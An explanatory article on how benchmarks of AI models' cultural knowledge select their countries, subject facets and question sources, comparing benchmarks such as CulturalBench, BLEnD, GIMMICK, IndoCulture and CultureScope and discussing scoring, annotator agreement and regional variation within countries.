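# How benchmarks of cultural knowledge choose their countries, facets and sources

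## What a cultural knowledge benchmark is and how one is built

A cultural knowledge benchmark is a set of questions that tests what an AI model knows about the foods, festivals, customs, crafts and history of different peoples. Some test language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and reply in text. Others test vision-language models, which also take pictures. Builders ask many models the same questions and count the right answers. They then compare the models with one another, but they are usually more interested in how one model's scores differ across countries.

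Most cultural knowledge benchmarks grew out of a worry that models learn from what people put online, which leaves out some of what people know. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the examples of what a family eats at a birthday and which sports children play at school, which everyone in a country knows but hardly anyone writes down. Companies also have a commercial reason to build these benchmarks. In *Introducing IndQA*, which announces a benchmark for India, OpenAI points out that India is ChatGPT's second largest market and that about a billion people there do not use English as their primary language. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba and several universities, followed with *CulturALL*, which tests multilingual and multicultural competence on "grounded tasks".

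### One question, from a habit to a score

People in Singapore reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this habit as its running example, and the example illustrates the decisions a benchmark builder has to make.

To choose the cultures, the researchers first listed countries and regions based on population and number of native speakers, looking for places that model developers tend to neglect. They then kept only those with at least ten active workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, because they needed five people from each place to check the questions. The final list of 45 countries and regions therefore depends partly on where Prolific has enough workers, which has little to do with culture.

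Builders also have to choose facets, the subject areas into which a benchmark divides culture, such as cuisine, clothing or rituals. Many fix the list before anyone writes a question. Chiu and colleagues instead asked their recruits to think of scenes from their own lives, then used the language model GPT-4o to sort the results into 17 topics, including food, gifts and punctuality.

A recruit types in an observation, such as that Singaporeans use tissue packets to reserve seats. An AI helper turns it into a question with four possible answers, which the recruit can edit. The recruit tries the question on a model and, if the model answers correctly, can make it harder using suggested tricks, such as negating it. Chiu and colleagues collected more than 3,600 questions this way and removed those with no tie to a particular region, which left just over 3,000.

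Five annotators (people recruited to write, answer or check questions) then answered each question. They had to have the right nationality and to have lived mainly in the place before the age of 18. They could tick several options, say that no option was correct, or say that they did not know. A question was kept only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions. This rule tends to exclude customs that only part of a country knows. Chiu and colleagues noticed this with Welsh customs, which people in England could not vouch for, and sent such questions to a second panel living in Wales.

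The surviving question reads "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?", with "Tissue" and "Book" among the options. Chiu and colleagues score it in two ways. In the easy version the model picks one of four options, so guessing earns 25%. In the hard version the model judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right, so guessing earns 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The best of the 29 models they tested, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the easy version and about 61% on the hard one. People scored 92.4%. Models have improved a good deal since o1, but the 28-point gap on the same 1,696 questions shows how much a single figure for a model's cultural knowledge can depend on the scoring method.

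A benchmark item is one question with its accepted answer and, in multimodal tests, its picture or video. It also has a country label and usually a facet label, which let the builders break down the score. It may include wrong options, known as distractors, and a country cue, a word that indicates which country is meant ("Singaporeans" in this example).

Items can differ in nearly all of these parts. In *GIMMICK*, Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues work from UNESCO's lists of intangible cultural heritage, the agency's term for living traditions such as rituals, performing arts, crafts and festivals. One entry, or element, is the cherry festival in Sefrou, Morocco. Its item has a festival photograph, the question "What title is given to the woman wearing the sash in the image?" and the answer "Cherry Queen", taken from UNESCO's description. There are no options, and there is no country cue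 unless the experimenters add a hint. A reply counts as correct if it begins with the accepted answer. Because this rule marks down loose naming and spelling, Schneider and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the replies. Scores went up, and models still did best on Western subjects.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*, each question in OpenAI's IndQA comes with an ideal answer and a detailed rubric, a list of points for grading a free-form reply.

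### What stands in for culture

The tissue packet and Cherry Queen examples don't rest on a definition of culture, which is normal. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on culture and language models, nearly all from 2020 to 2024, and found that none explicitly defined culture. A few described it in very general terms, such as the way of life of a group of people. In practice, what a paper meant by culture depended on what its dataset covered, such as food.

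Adilazuarda and colleagues call such stand-ins proxies and sort them into two kinds. A demographic proxy is a label for a group of people, and the seven they found in use are region, language, ethnicity, religion, race, gender and education. A semantic proxy is a subject on which groups differ, and the five they found are food and drink, personal names, emotions and values, relations in society and politics, and a mixed category of technology and basic actions. Every study needs both a group and a subject. The Sefrou item combines a country (Morocco) with a festival, and the tissue item combines Singapore with a rule of everyday behaviour.

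Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as the proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. Adilazuarda and colleagues took their scheme for semantic proxies from a list of 21 domains of meaning that an earlier study had found to vary with culture. The papers used only four of the 21. The domains they didn't use include kinship, clothing and the house, though benchmarks with pictures, which the survey left out, do cover clothing.

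Adilazuarda and colleagues argue that a benchmark doesn't need a definition of culture. They consider culture too abstract to measure directly, so they think it is sensible to measure some concrete part of it, provided the builder says which part. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) grants that culture is hard to define and uses as its proxy the things people in a region generally know, such as local dishes, history and places. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations sections of 57 papers and finds that many report the same problems. About 40% acknowledge covering too few cultures, and about 37% acknowledge that their proxy is too narrow or too coarse. Nationality, the proxy in 36% of the papers, drew particular criticism because borders are political and the people within them differ. Zhou and colleagues see these problems as signs of a missing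 theory, which more data will not supply.

Both positions can be right because they concern different uses of a score. Benchmark builders can write and mark the tissue question without a theory of culture, but they need one to treat the total score on 1,696 such questions as a measure of cultural understanding. Anthropologists would object to that use because the item is a "thin" description, an outsider's note of what people do. A "thick" description, in the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's sense, would include how Singaporeans themselves explain the habit.

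### Facts, values and conduct

Proxies describe whom and what a benchmark covers. They leave open what the model has to do with the material, and here benchmarks that all have "culture" in their descriptions turn out to measure quite different abilities. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, went through 20 hand-picked benchmarks and found four ways of framing culture:

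- **Knowledge.** Culture is a body of facts, traditions and symbols that one can recall or recognise. CulturalBench belongs here.
- **Preference.** Culture is a set of shared moral, social or political attitudes, which builders usually take from surveys or from pooled judgements. An example is NormAd, in which models judge whether behaviour in everyday scenes from 75 countries is acceptable.
- **Dynamics.** Culture is something people do in a particular situation, through talk, stories and shows of emotion. CuLEmo, a test of how models recognise emotion across cultures, is one of the examples.
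- **Bias.** Culture enters through stereotypes, and the test is whether a model repeats them. BBQ, a set of questions that bring out stereotyped answers, is typical.

Cultural knowledge benchmarks use the first framing, though the categories can overlap. AlKhamissi and colleagues put BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. The dynamics label is a little hard to follow, because BLEnD's items are short questions like "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", with the country's name filled in, and contain no scene or conversation.

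The tissue packet shows how these abilities differ. A model may know that the packet means the seat is taken. Whether it is fair to hold a seat that way is a matter of values, and a model could have a view on it, or imitate the average Singaporean's view, without knowing what the packet means. Conduct matters when a visitor asks an assistant whether to move the packet and sit down, and the assistant has to see that the custom applies and say so tactfully. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe the field's two aims, that systems should know cultural facts and that they should apply them appropriately. A high recall score is some evidence that a system can apply the facts appropriately, but no evidence that it does.

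Values also need a different kind of marking. Researchers put survey questions to the model and compare its replies with the distribution of replies from people in the country, so there is no single correct answer. Knowledge questions do have accepted answers, but many of these began as opinions that several people from the place gave independently. CulturalBench includes questions on when people in Germany commonly marry and how late to arrive at a birthday party in Peru. A model can report these norms without sharing them, but each norm is whatever at least four out of five recruits said it was. Myung and colleagues are more lenient, accepting any answer that their annotators gave. On average, 3.16 of their five annotators agreed on the most popular answer.

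Even a benchmark that claims to cover more than facts may test only facts. Schneider and colleagues say that GIMMICK covers all five semantic proxies, including emotions and values. Yet their instructions for writing the picture questions rule out answers like "solidarity" and "community" because these cannot be photographed. The picture questions can therefore test whether a model knows the name of a ritual, but hardly what values its performers hold.

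### The main benchmarks side by side

The seven benchmarks in the table differ in almost every choice described so far. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Nayak, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduces CulturalVQA, which draws on CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements that other researchers had extracted from web pages. The item counts for CulturalVQA and SEA-VQA, a picture test for Southeast Asia, come from a comparison by Schneider and colleagues.

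| Benchmark | Year | Cultures | Facets | Items | Source of the questions | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-VQA, as listed by Schneider and colleagues | 2024 | 8 countries | UNESCO-listed heritage | 1,999 | Pictures from UNESCO's heritage collection | Text and pictures |
| CulturalVQA, Nayak and colleagues | 2024 | 11 countries | 5: food, drink, clothing, rituals, traditions | 2,378 | Concepts and pictures from a web corpus | Text and pictures |
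| CVQA, Romero and colleagues | 2024 | 30 countries, 31 languages | 10 | 10,374 | Fluent speakers who know the place | Text and pictures |
| BLEnD, Myung and colleagues | 2024 | 16 countries or regions, 13 languages | 6 | 52,557 | Native annotators, from 500 templates | Text |
| CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues | 2024 | 45 countries or regions | 17, found afterwards | 1,696 | People from the place, with an AI helper | Text |
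| GIMMICK, Schneider and colleagues | 2025 | 144 countries | 57 in the picture and video questions | 7,239 | UNESCO's intangible heritage lists; GPT-4o drafted the picture questions | Text, pictures, video |
| IndQA, OpenAI | 2025 | India, 12 languages | 10 | 2,278 | 261 domain experts | Text |

The item counts are the most misleading column. BLEnD's 52,557 items come from only 500 question templates, which annotators answered for each of 16 places. Models are asked each question in English and the local language, which makes 15,000 short-answer questions (the United States and Britain need only English). The other 37,557 items are multiple-choice versions. Schneider and colleagues' comparison lists CulturalBench with 6,135 items because it counts each of the 1,227 questions in the first release five times, once as multiple choice and four times as true or false. The final release has 1,696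 questions. WorldCuisines has by far the largest total in that comparison, 1.15 million, and covers 189 countries but only one facet, food.

The number of questions per country affects how precisely a benchmark can measure what a model knows about each country. BLEnD has 500 for each place, CVQA has at least 200 for each country-language pair, and CulturalBench averages 38 per country or region. GIMMICK has about 15 picture questions per country, so a model whose true score is 60% could easily score 40% or 80% by chance. The GIMMICK paper therefore reports results for six world regions and advises against drawing conclusions about single countries. Zhou and colleagues describe a general trade-off between covering many cultures and covering any of them in detail. IndQA is an extreme example of detailed coverage, with 2,278 questions about one country.

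## Choosing the cultures: countries, regions and groups within them

The benchmarks in the table above cover from one to 144 countries. Researchers usually choose countries based on a resource they can already use, such as a pool of paid workers, a network of colleagues, a website or a survey. People missing from that resource will also be missing from the benchmark.

### Where the lists come from

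Crowd-work platforms have active workers in surprisingly few countries. Chiu and colleagues found workers from 45 places on Prolific for CulturalBench. The CulturalVQA team had more trouble, as an appendix to *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* describes. They had planned to cover about 100 countries with questions written by GPT-4. But GPT-4 scored above 90% on countries such as India, Germany and Poland, and the questions needed little cultural knowledge, so the team switched to human writers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, they found almost no active workers outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil. They tried eight more countries, including Indonesia, Japan, Germany and Morocco, but hardly anyone came forward. They eventually turned to Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and to Mila, an AI institute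 in Quebec with members from many countries.

They chose their final 11 countries to represent different cultural categories in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and deliberately took five from its African-Islamic category, which other benchmarks tend to neglect. The list still has no Arab or Southeast Asian countries. Platforms also miss people within the countries they reach. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) recruited Indians through Prolific. They warn that its workers there probably lean towards English speakers and people who are digitally connected, so rural customs may differ from those they recorded.

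Volunteers can fill some of these gaps. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions for *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, in return for co-authorship rather than pay. The organisers spread the call for contributors through online communities, grassroots groups that work on languages with little digital text, social media and personal contacts. A benchmark like this covers a people if one of its members works in language technology and hears about the call, so it can include a small population with an active group of researchers and miss a large one with none.

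A benchmark may also rely on a few volunteers to cover many countries. Schneider and colleagues recruited 18 through their research network to work on GIMMICK's picture questions. These volunteers had spent most of their lives in 10 countries, while GIMMICK as a whole covers 144, so most of its countries had no annotator who knew them from living there.

Other teams take whichever countries a reference work describes. GIMMICK does this with UNESCO's lists, and at least two benchmarks, *NormAd* (2024) and CultureLens, do it with the Cultural Atlas, a website of the Australian broadcaster SBS that describes customs country by country. For CultureLens, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026, *The Culture Within*) had a language model turn the website's profiles into 9,261 short scenarios. Both benchmarks cover 75 countries, and both omit any country the website's editors have not written up. Because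 any mistake or simplification in a profile can carry over into both, a good score on one adds little evidence to a good score on the other.

In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead chose 77 countries and territories from the Inglehart–Welzel map for CulShield, their benchmark of just over 2,000 taboos. The map places countries according to how their people answer the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Choosing from the map spreads a benchmark over different kinds of society, which recruiting from a pool of workers doesn't do by itself. But many countries lack the survey data needed to appear on the map. Arif and colleagues found World Values Survey data for only 43 of their 75 countries. The map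 also groups countries by attitudes, so two countries close together on it may have quite different taboos about food or gifts.

Global PIQA's organisers started from languages and considered countries second. Each question set has a code for its language and script, with a region added only if the contributors wrote in a particular dialect, such as Brazilian Portuguese. The 136 language varieties cover 113 languages if scripts and regions are ignored. Starting from languages makes it easier to include peoples who have no state or who live on both sides of a border. *From Facts to Folklore* (Chowdhury, Haque et al., 2025), for example, tests knowledge of the folk traditions, cooking and dialects of Bengali speakers, who live mainly in Bangladesh and eastern India. However, this approach has no separate category for people who have kept their customs but lost their ancestral language, and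 it may group countries that share a language under one label.

Scores by language are also harder to interpret, because a low score on the customs of a people may mean only that the model reads their language badly. Global PIQA has a second set of about 100 questions on matters like the properties of objects, which the organisers kept as free of culture as they could and had translated into 131 language varieties. The best commercial model's accuracy on this set still differed by 68 points between its best and worst languages.

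### Many cultures or much about each

Zhou and colleagues counted how often researchers acknowledged such gaps in a sample of papers from 2022 to 2024. The most common limitation researchers reported was covering too few cultures, and in 28% of the papers they reported that their labels were too coarse to capture differences within a group. These counts probably understate the problems, because researchers report only the limitations they notice and choose to mention. Zhou and colleagues also intend their sample to illustrate the field rather than cover all of it.

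They trace the gaps to a trade-off between inclusiveness (covering many cultures) and nuance (covering each in detail). Researchers who want to cover many cultures tend to rely on nationality and existing surveys, because these are available almost everywhere in a comparable form. Detail usually has to come from local people, who take time to find, instruct and check.

Covering the regions within a country takes many writers. For CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues let each recruit write at most three to seven questions, depending on how many people they could find in a place. *IndoCulture* (Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) asked each writer for 150 questions about one Indonesian province, spread over 66 subtopics from breakfast to inheritance. It used 22 writers, two to a province, to cover eleven provinces. Using 22 writers for each of CulturalBench's 45 places would take 990. Language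 models can write questions far more cheaply, as Arif and colleagues showed, but those questions can't go beyond the detail in the source text.

### Whether a country is a culture

AlKhamissi and colleagues, among the strongest critics of national labels, object to more than their coarseness. They take up the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson's 1992 argument that nation-states are political constructions. Colonial rule, migration and shifting economies set and changed their borders, so there is no reason to expect a shared way of life to stop at them.

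Cultural differences within a country can make its annotators disagree, as the results for CulturalVQA show. The researchers marked each annotator's answers against those of the other annotators for the same country. People scored more than 80% for Iran but only 62% for Nigeria and 56% for Rwanda. Nigerian annotators who were asked what the people in one picture were beating answered "Ìlù", "Igba" and "drums". The first is a type of drum in Yoruba culture and the second in Igbo culture, so both answers were right. Poor questions also explain part of the disagreement. One asked where in Rwanda the pictured crops mostly grow, and the annotators named three different districts.

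Such disagreement can make a model's scores misleading. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in that 2024 comparison, scored 57% for Iran and 46% for Rwanda, but it was more than 20 points behind people for Iran and only about 10 behind for Rwanda. Some of its apparent ignorance about Rwanda comes from scoring answers as if everyone in the country agreed.

Benchmarks tend not to treat people who live outside their country of origin, or belong to a minority inside it, as separate groups. For the first version of CulturalBench, which *CulturalTeaming* (2024) describes, participants named their culture in their own words, and the researchers sorted the replies into larger groups. "Chinese-American" and "Chinese immigrants" became Chinese, "South India" became Indian and "Maori" became New Zealander. Besides its Welsh panel, the later version used African American annotators for questions that called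 for them, but Chiu and colleagues mention such smaller groups only for a few places, such as the United States and Britain.

Labels can also be too broad. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that SeaExam, a benchmark for Southeast Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and that LLM-GLOBE, a test of cultural values, treats the Arabic language as "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. A single national label would be too narrow for a tradition that several countries share, so Schneider and colleagues give each heritage item a list of countries of origin.

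It isn't always clear which benchmarks the objection applies to. In their overview, AlKhamissi and colleagues fault six for equating nation and culture, including BLEnD, which they also praise for comparing regions within countries. They do not fault CulturalBench or NormAd, although both sort their questions by country. One could defend treating these benchmarks differently, since a country label may be either a way of filing questions or a claim about what everyone in the country does, but readers of a table of scores by country will usually take it as a claim about everyone.

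The simplest argument for using countries as the unit is that researchers can recruit people by nationality, for example through Prolific. Smaller units can be harder to recruit for. Madhusudan and colleagues wanted to divide India finely, but stopped at five regions because they couldn't find and pay enough people for more. Many things that a user might ask about are also national, such as currency, public holidays and the law. AlKhamissi and colleagues agree that the nation is useful for regulation and for some comparisons, but want benchmarks to treat it as "one layer among many".

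There is also some evidence that country labels carry information. Arif and colleagues asked three models for advice in everyday situations and used other models to judge whether the advice fitted the Cultural Atlas. When the question named no country, the advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The models have evidently learned something about individual countries, but this test can't show whether it describes most people in a country, because the Cultural Atlas itself consists of national profiles.

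Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of the field should describe its aim as localisation, the software industry's word for adapting a product to its users. A developer who localises a product has to say who the users are and what the product does, which determines which groups matter. Their examples include an image generator that should show the local currency, for which country is almost exactly the right unit, and a shopping agent that must not buy food against a customer's religious dietary laws, for which religion matters more than nationality. For a health chatbot, they think that how much people know about medicine may be a more useful way to group users than nationality.

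This seems the best answer to the dispute, but it justifies using countries only for some purposes. It is little help to a general benchmark like CulturalBench, which is not tied to any product. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about websites that offer "Spanish" without saying which variety. The choice is reasonable, but it favours some varieties over others, and the developer should say so.

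### Provinces, states and peoples

A growing number of benchmarks use units smaller than a country. The simplest way is to keep the country as the main unit and add a second label where necessary. CulShield, by He and colleagues, does this when it tags a taboo against eating horse, mule or donkey meat with the Tu, an ethnic group in China. More ambitious projects divide up a whole country.

Indonesia has more than 1,300 recognised ethnic groups and over 700 languages. IndoCulture covers eleven provinces across the main islands, Bali and East Nusa Tenggara. Its questions were written by local people who had lived in their province for at least ten years. Each question gives the beginning of a short story and three ways to continue it. In one, a groom in traditional Acehnese dress wears a rencong, a machete or a sikin at his waist. The writers tried to choose wrong answers that could be right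 in another province, so that general knowledge of Indonesia would not be enough to answer correctly. A question was dropped if a second writer from the same province got it wrong. After this and further checks, 2,429 of the 3,162 questions remained.

The writers also marked whether each question was specific to their province, and the researchers checked these marks with a search engine. Although the writers set out to describe their own provinces, the share of specific questions ranges from 58% in West Java to 90% in South Sulawesi. The 27 models that Mahendra and colleagues tested in 2024 generally did better on some provinces, such as Bali and West Java, than on others. For West Java, this may be partly because so many of its questions are about customs found across Indonesia. For Bali, where 76% of the questions are specific, fame abroad is a more likely reason.

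*SANSKRITI* (2025) covers all 28 of India's states and its 8 union territories with 21,853 questions, some of which ask the model to name the state that a custom comes from. It had 40 annotators for these 36 places, so most probably had only one or two who knew them well. *SaudiCulture* tests regional knowledge within Saudi Arabia.

France is a useful case because it is rich and well documented, so a gap between its regions can't be explained by a general lack of text. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) has 3,132 multiple-choice questions on the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica, which Gemini 3 Flash drafted from French documents. A language model also graded most of the questions on how regional they were. A question can't get the top grade if its answer stays the same when another region's name is substituted. Other benchmark builders could use the same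 test for countries.

Accuracy in CARTE differs by twelve points between the best-known and the least-known region. Small models run on a researcher's own machines answered at most about 76% of the questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95%. An older Gemini model wrote the drafts, which may have helped the newer one. Still, its score suggests that the strongest current models know most of what CARTE tests about any region. Many of the questions concern the economy, transport and population, so a high score doesn't quite show knowledge of local customs. The benchmark also leaves out the five overseas regions, from Guadeloupe to Mayotte, where the culture probably differs most from that of Paris.

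IndoCulture, SANSKRITI and CARTE can show how much models know about each region, but not how much the regions differ, because they have different questions for each. Madhusudan and colleagues put the same 611 questions to five people in each of five Indian regions, and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five people gave it. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, and the answer was the same everywhere for only 52 of these (39%). For example, new parents most often get jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. Shops offer their main discounts around Diwali in most regions but around Durga Puja in the East.

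The 39% figure slightly overstates how divided India is, because one dissenting region is enough to break the agreement and the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions that both could answer. Even so, regional disagreement is a serious problem for benchmarks with a single Indian answer. Five recruits from all over India would often fail to reach a four-out-of-five majority, and the question would be dropped. If most of them happened to come from one region, the benchmark would record that region's custom as the Indian answer.

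Models make a similar substitution. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79 questions whose options were the answers of different regions, without saying which was which. With no preference, the models would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. They chose Central India's 25% to 29% of the time and North India's 22% to 26%, while most of them chose the West's and East's less often than expected. The researchers think this is because Hindi, the main language of the North and Centre, dominates Indian-language text online and the film industry. Models with this bias would score higher on a national benchmark whose annotators came mainly from the North and Centre.

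Dividing a country into regions still leaves differences within each region. Recruits from the East of India agreed on only 54% of the 515 questions that had an accepted answer somewhere in the country, and Madhusudan and colleagues note that religion, caste, gender and whether someone lives in a town or a rural area may matter as much as geography. Ethnic groups also vary internally, so *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) sorts its questions by two Nigerian states, Imo and Ebonyi, to test whether models can tell apart the customs of two Igbo groups. These differences fit the theory that Zhou and colleagues borrow from linguistics, in which a person belongs to several groups at once and draws on different ones in different situations, so there is no smallest unit at which everyone agrees.

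The right size of unit also depends on the subject. Madhusudan and colleagues found that all five regions gave the same answer to 23% of the questions on traffic and transport, but to under 2% of those on festivals and rituals. (These shares are lower than the 39% because they include questions that some regions could not settle. Counted this way, the figure for all subjects is 10%.) The law on tinted car windows is the same across India, while the game people associate with the harvest festival is bull-taming in the South and kite-flying in the Centre. A single answer for all of India is therefore much safer in a benchmark about traffic than in one about festivals.

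## Choosing the facets: food, festivals, customs and the rest

Indians agree much more about traffic than about festivals, so a benchmark's mix of subjects affects how far one can trust its answers. The mix also affects scores, since models do better on some subjects than others. What a benchmark covers depends partly on whether its builders listed the facets before or after collecting questions.

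### Lists made before and after the questions

CulturalVQA and BLEnD both started from a list of facets. BLEnD's list covers food, sports, family, education, holidays and work-life. CVQA took its ten categories from an older dataset of questions about images. A fixed list lets builders ask for questions on every facet in every country, but a custom that fits none of the facets will probably be left out.

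More detailed headings can help. *MSQA* (2026), a set of short factual questions in many languages, gives its annotators several sub-categories under each heading to steer them towards things that only someone familiar with the culture would know. Those under social norms include the meanings of body language and the rules of traditional games, and those under language include words with no equivalent elsewhere and indirect ways of refusing. A writer given only the heading "language" would probably think of proverbs first.

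Sorting questions into topics after collecting them, as CulturalBench does, can bring up topics that a planner may overlook. Four of its 17 topics (greetings, dining, gifts, and visiting and punctuality) concern manners between hosts, guests and acquaintances, which have no heading in BLEnD. But this method doesn't ensure that each country has questions on each topic. CulturalBench has only about two questions per topic for each country, too few to show that a model knows more about weddings in Peru than in Germany.

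*CultureForest* (2026), which tests whether models can apply social norms in everyday scenes, compares its subjects with those of six other text benchmarks. Two of the six are deliberately narrow (one covers food and the other politeness), and a third tests reasoning. The table below shows the other three beside *CultureForest*. NativQA, the only one not introduced earlier, has about 64,000 everyday questions with short answers.

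| Subject with its own heading | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NativQA | *CultureForest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festivals and holidays | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Work or business | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Food | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Family | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Religion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Language or communication | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Clothing | no | yes | yes | no |
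| Greetings or etiquette | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sport | yes | no | yes | no |
| Personal names | no | no | yes | yes |
| Buildings | no | no | no | no |
| History | no | no | no | no |

Only festivals and work have a heading in all four benchmarks. A model that knew every country's dishes but none of its manners would score higher on BLEnD than on CultureForest, although both aim to cover everyday life.

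A benchmark can also include a facet but have few questions on it. *CultureForest* takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, and its eight headings match sections of that website. Etiquette and important dates supply 46% of its 5,378 questions, while religion has 131 and family only 66, little more than one per country. The selection rules may explain some of this imbalance. *CultureForest* excludes norms that language models judged acceptable to break, and each question needed three different norms on the same topic, at least one of them strict. Rules about how to hand over a gift probably meet these requirements more often than rules about family life.

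### CultureScope, a list derived from theory

In *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks choose their facets by intuition and leave out much of culture. With experts in cultural studies, they built a much longer list based on the "cultural iceberg", an image they trace to the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's 1976 book *Beyond Culture*. The visible tip includes festivals and greetings, and the larger part below the water consists of the assumptions behind them, such as those about family or authority.

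Their list has three layers, divided into five categories, 18 topics and 140 "dimensions". The top layer, institutional norms, has 40 dimensions, including famous rivers, holidays, parking rules and the order of day and month in a date. The middle layer, behavioural patterns, has 69, such as whether guests take off their shoes, how much eye contact is polite, and proverbs. The deepest layer, core values and social structures, has about 30, including the role of women in the family, attitudes to hierarchy and which jokes to avoid.

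Theory seems to have shaped the choice of layers more than their contents. Eighteen dimensions concern business meetings and eleven concern financial markets, including tax and the regulation of financial technology. Traditional music and dance share one dimension, and there are none for buildings or sport. Most of the entries on values repeat the scheme of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared national values using surveys. The list is longer than BLEnD's but not obviously better balanced.

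Dividing culture into dimensions lets researchers build questions automatically, because each dimension doubles as a search term. Zhang and colleagues join a dimension to the name of a culture, as in "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture", and search Google. GPT-4o filters the pages and reduces them to short statements, for example that fire is prominent in Las Fallas, a festival in Valencia. The researchers add statements from specialist websites, including the Cultural Atlas. A language model then writes a question and a reference answer from a random set of these statements. Some questions require the tested model to give a fact or explain the meaning behind a custom, and others require it to spot a stereotype or combine several facts.

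Zhang and colleagues used this method for Chinese culture and for Spanish-speaking cultures, in English and in the local language. It produced nearly 12,000 statements and about 44,000 questions. They could add another culture by changing the culture's name in the searches.

A language model compared each statement with its web page and looked for contradictions between question, answer and statement. Two people per culture also checked a sample, accepting 97% to 99% of the statements and at least 99% of the questions. These checks should catch garbled items and wrong answers, but they don't establish whether people in Spain or China would recognise the customs as their own. Zhang and colleagues mostly trusted Google's top five results to be reliable, having found them consistently good.

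Models did well on the benchmark from the start. On questions in English about Spanish-speaking cultures, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88% and GPT-4o 87.5%. On questions in Chinese about China, Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 89%. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, write that the benchmark left little room for improvement when it appeared. They think this is typical of tests of encyclopedic facts, which every model has been trained on from the web.

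Easy questions and lenient marking probably contributed as well. One question asks what is prominent at Las Fallas. The correct answer is fireworks and bonfires, and the other options are ice sculptures, water fountains and sandcastles. An open-ended answer counts as wrong only if it conflicts with the reference answer, so a vague reply can pass.

The scores are also less informative about individual dimensions than a list of 140 suggests. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues publish are consistent with a test of 560 questions per culture and language, or four per dimension. Business meetings would then account for 13% of a model's score. Results for groups of dimensions are a little more informative. In the deepest layer, for instance, nearly all the models did well on Spanish family life when asked in English and badly when asked in Spanish, while the reverse was true for religion.

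### What people name when asked about their culture

In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2026) grouped the subjects of existing benchmarks and used a language model to suggest more. They drew up a second list from anthropology, sociology and linguistics, then reconciled the two. The final list has 13 topics in three domains: what people make, what they do, and what they know and value. It still reflects the views of researchers and does not show how much each topic matters to the people concerned.

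Another Google team, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), tried to measure that in *Cultural Authenticity*. They used data from an online survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, reported in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026). One question asked people to describe in their own words the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues took the answers from nine of the countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort them into 11 facets adapted from Dev and colleagues' list.

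For each country they then calculated a "cultural importance vector", a row of 11 numbers that give each facet's share of the labels. In Brazil, 147 of 464 labels were for architecture and physical spaces, 85 for social practices and customs, 54 for values, norms, beliefs and morality, and 50 for cuisine. Dividing by 464 gives 31.7%, 18.3%, 11.6% and 10.8%. Performance and art had 7.5%, as did events, and fashion had nothing. (Another 12 labels were "other". Leaving them out raises each share slightly, so that the 11 add up to 100%.)

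Averaged over the nine countries, architecture and physical spaces received 45% of the labels, customs 14%, cuisine 7%, fashion 1.5% and sport 0.5%. Architecture came first in every country, ranging from 32% in Brazil to 56% in Japan. If these figures measure importance, text benchmarks have neglected the facet that people care about most. CulturalVQA, which covers food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions, would include only about a quarter of what people named.

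The number of labels equals the number of people surveyed in Brazil, France, Japan and Mexico, so each person seems to have contributed only one label, however many things they mentioned. The instructions to Gemini also asked for the single best category, although the paper's examples show several labels for some answers. One French respondent listed bread, wine, cheese, berets, gestures and a complaining tone. If such an answer gets only one label, the method understates anything that people tend to mention along with other things, as they often do with food.

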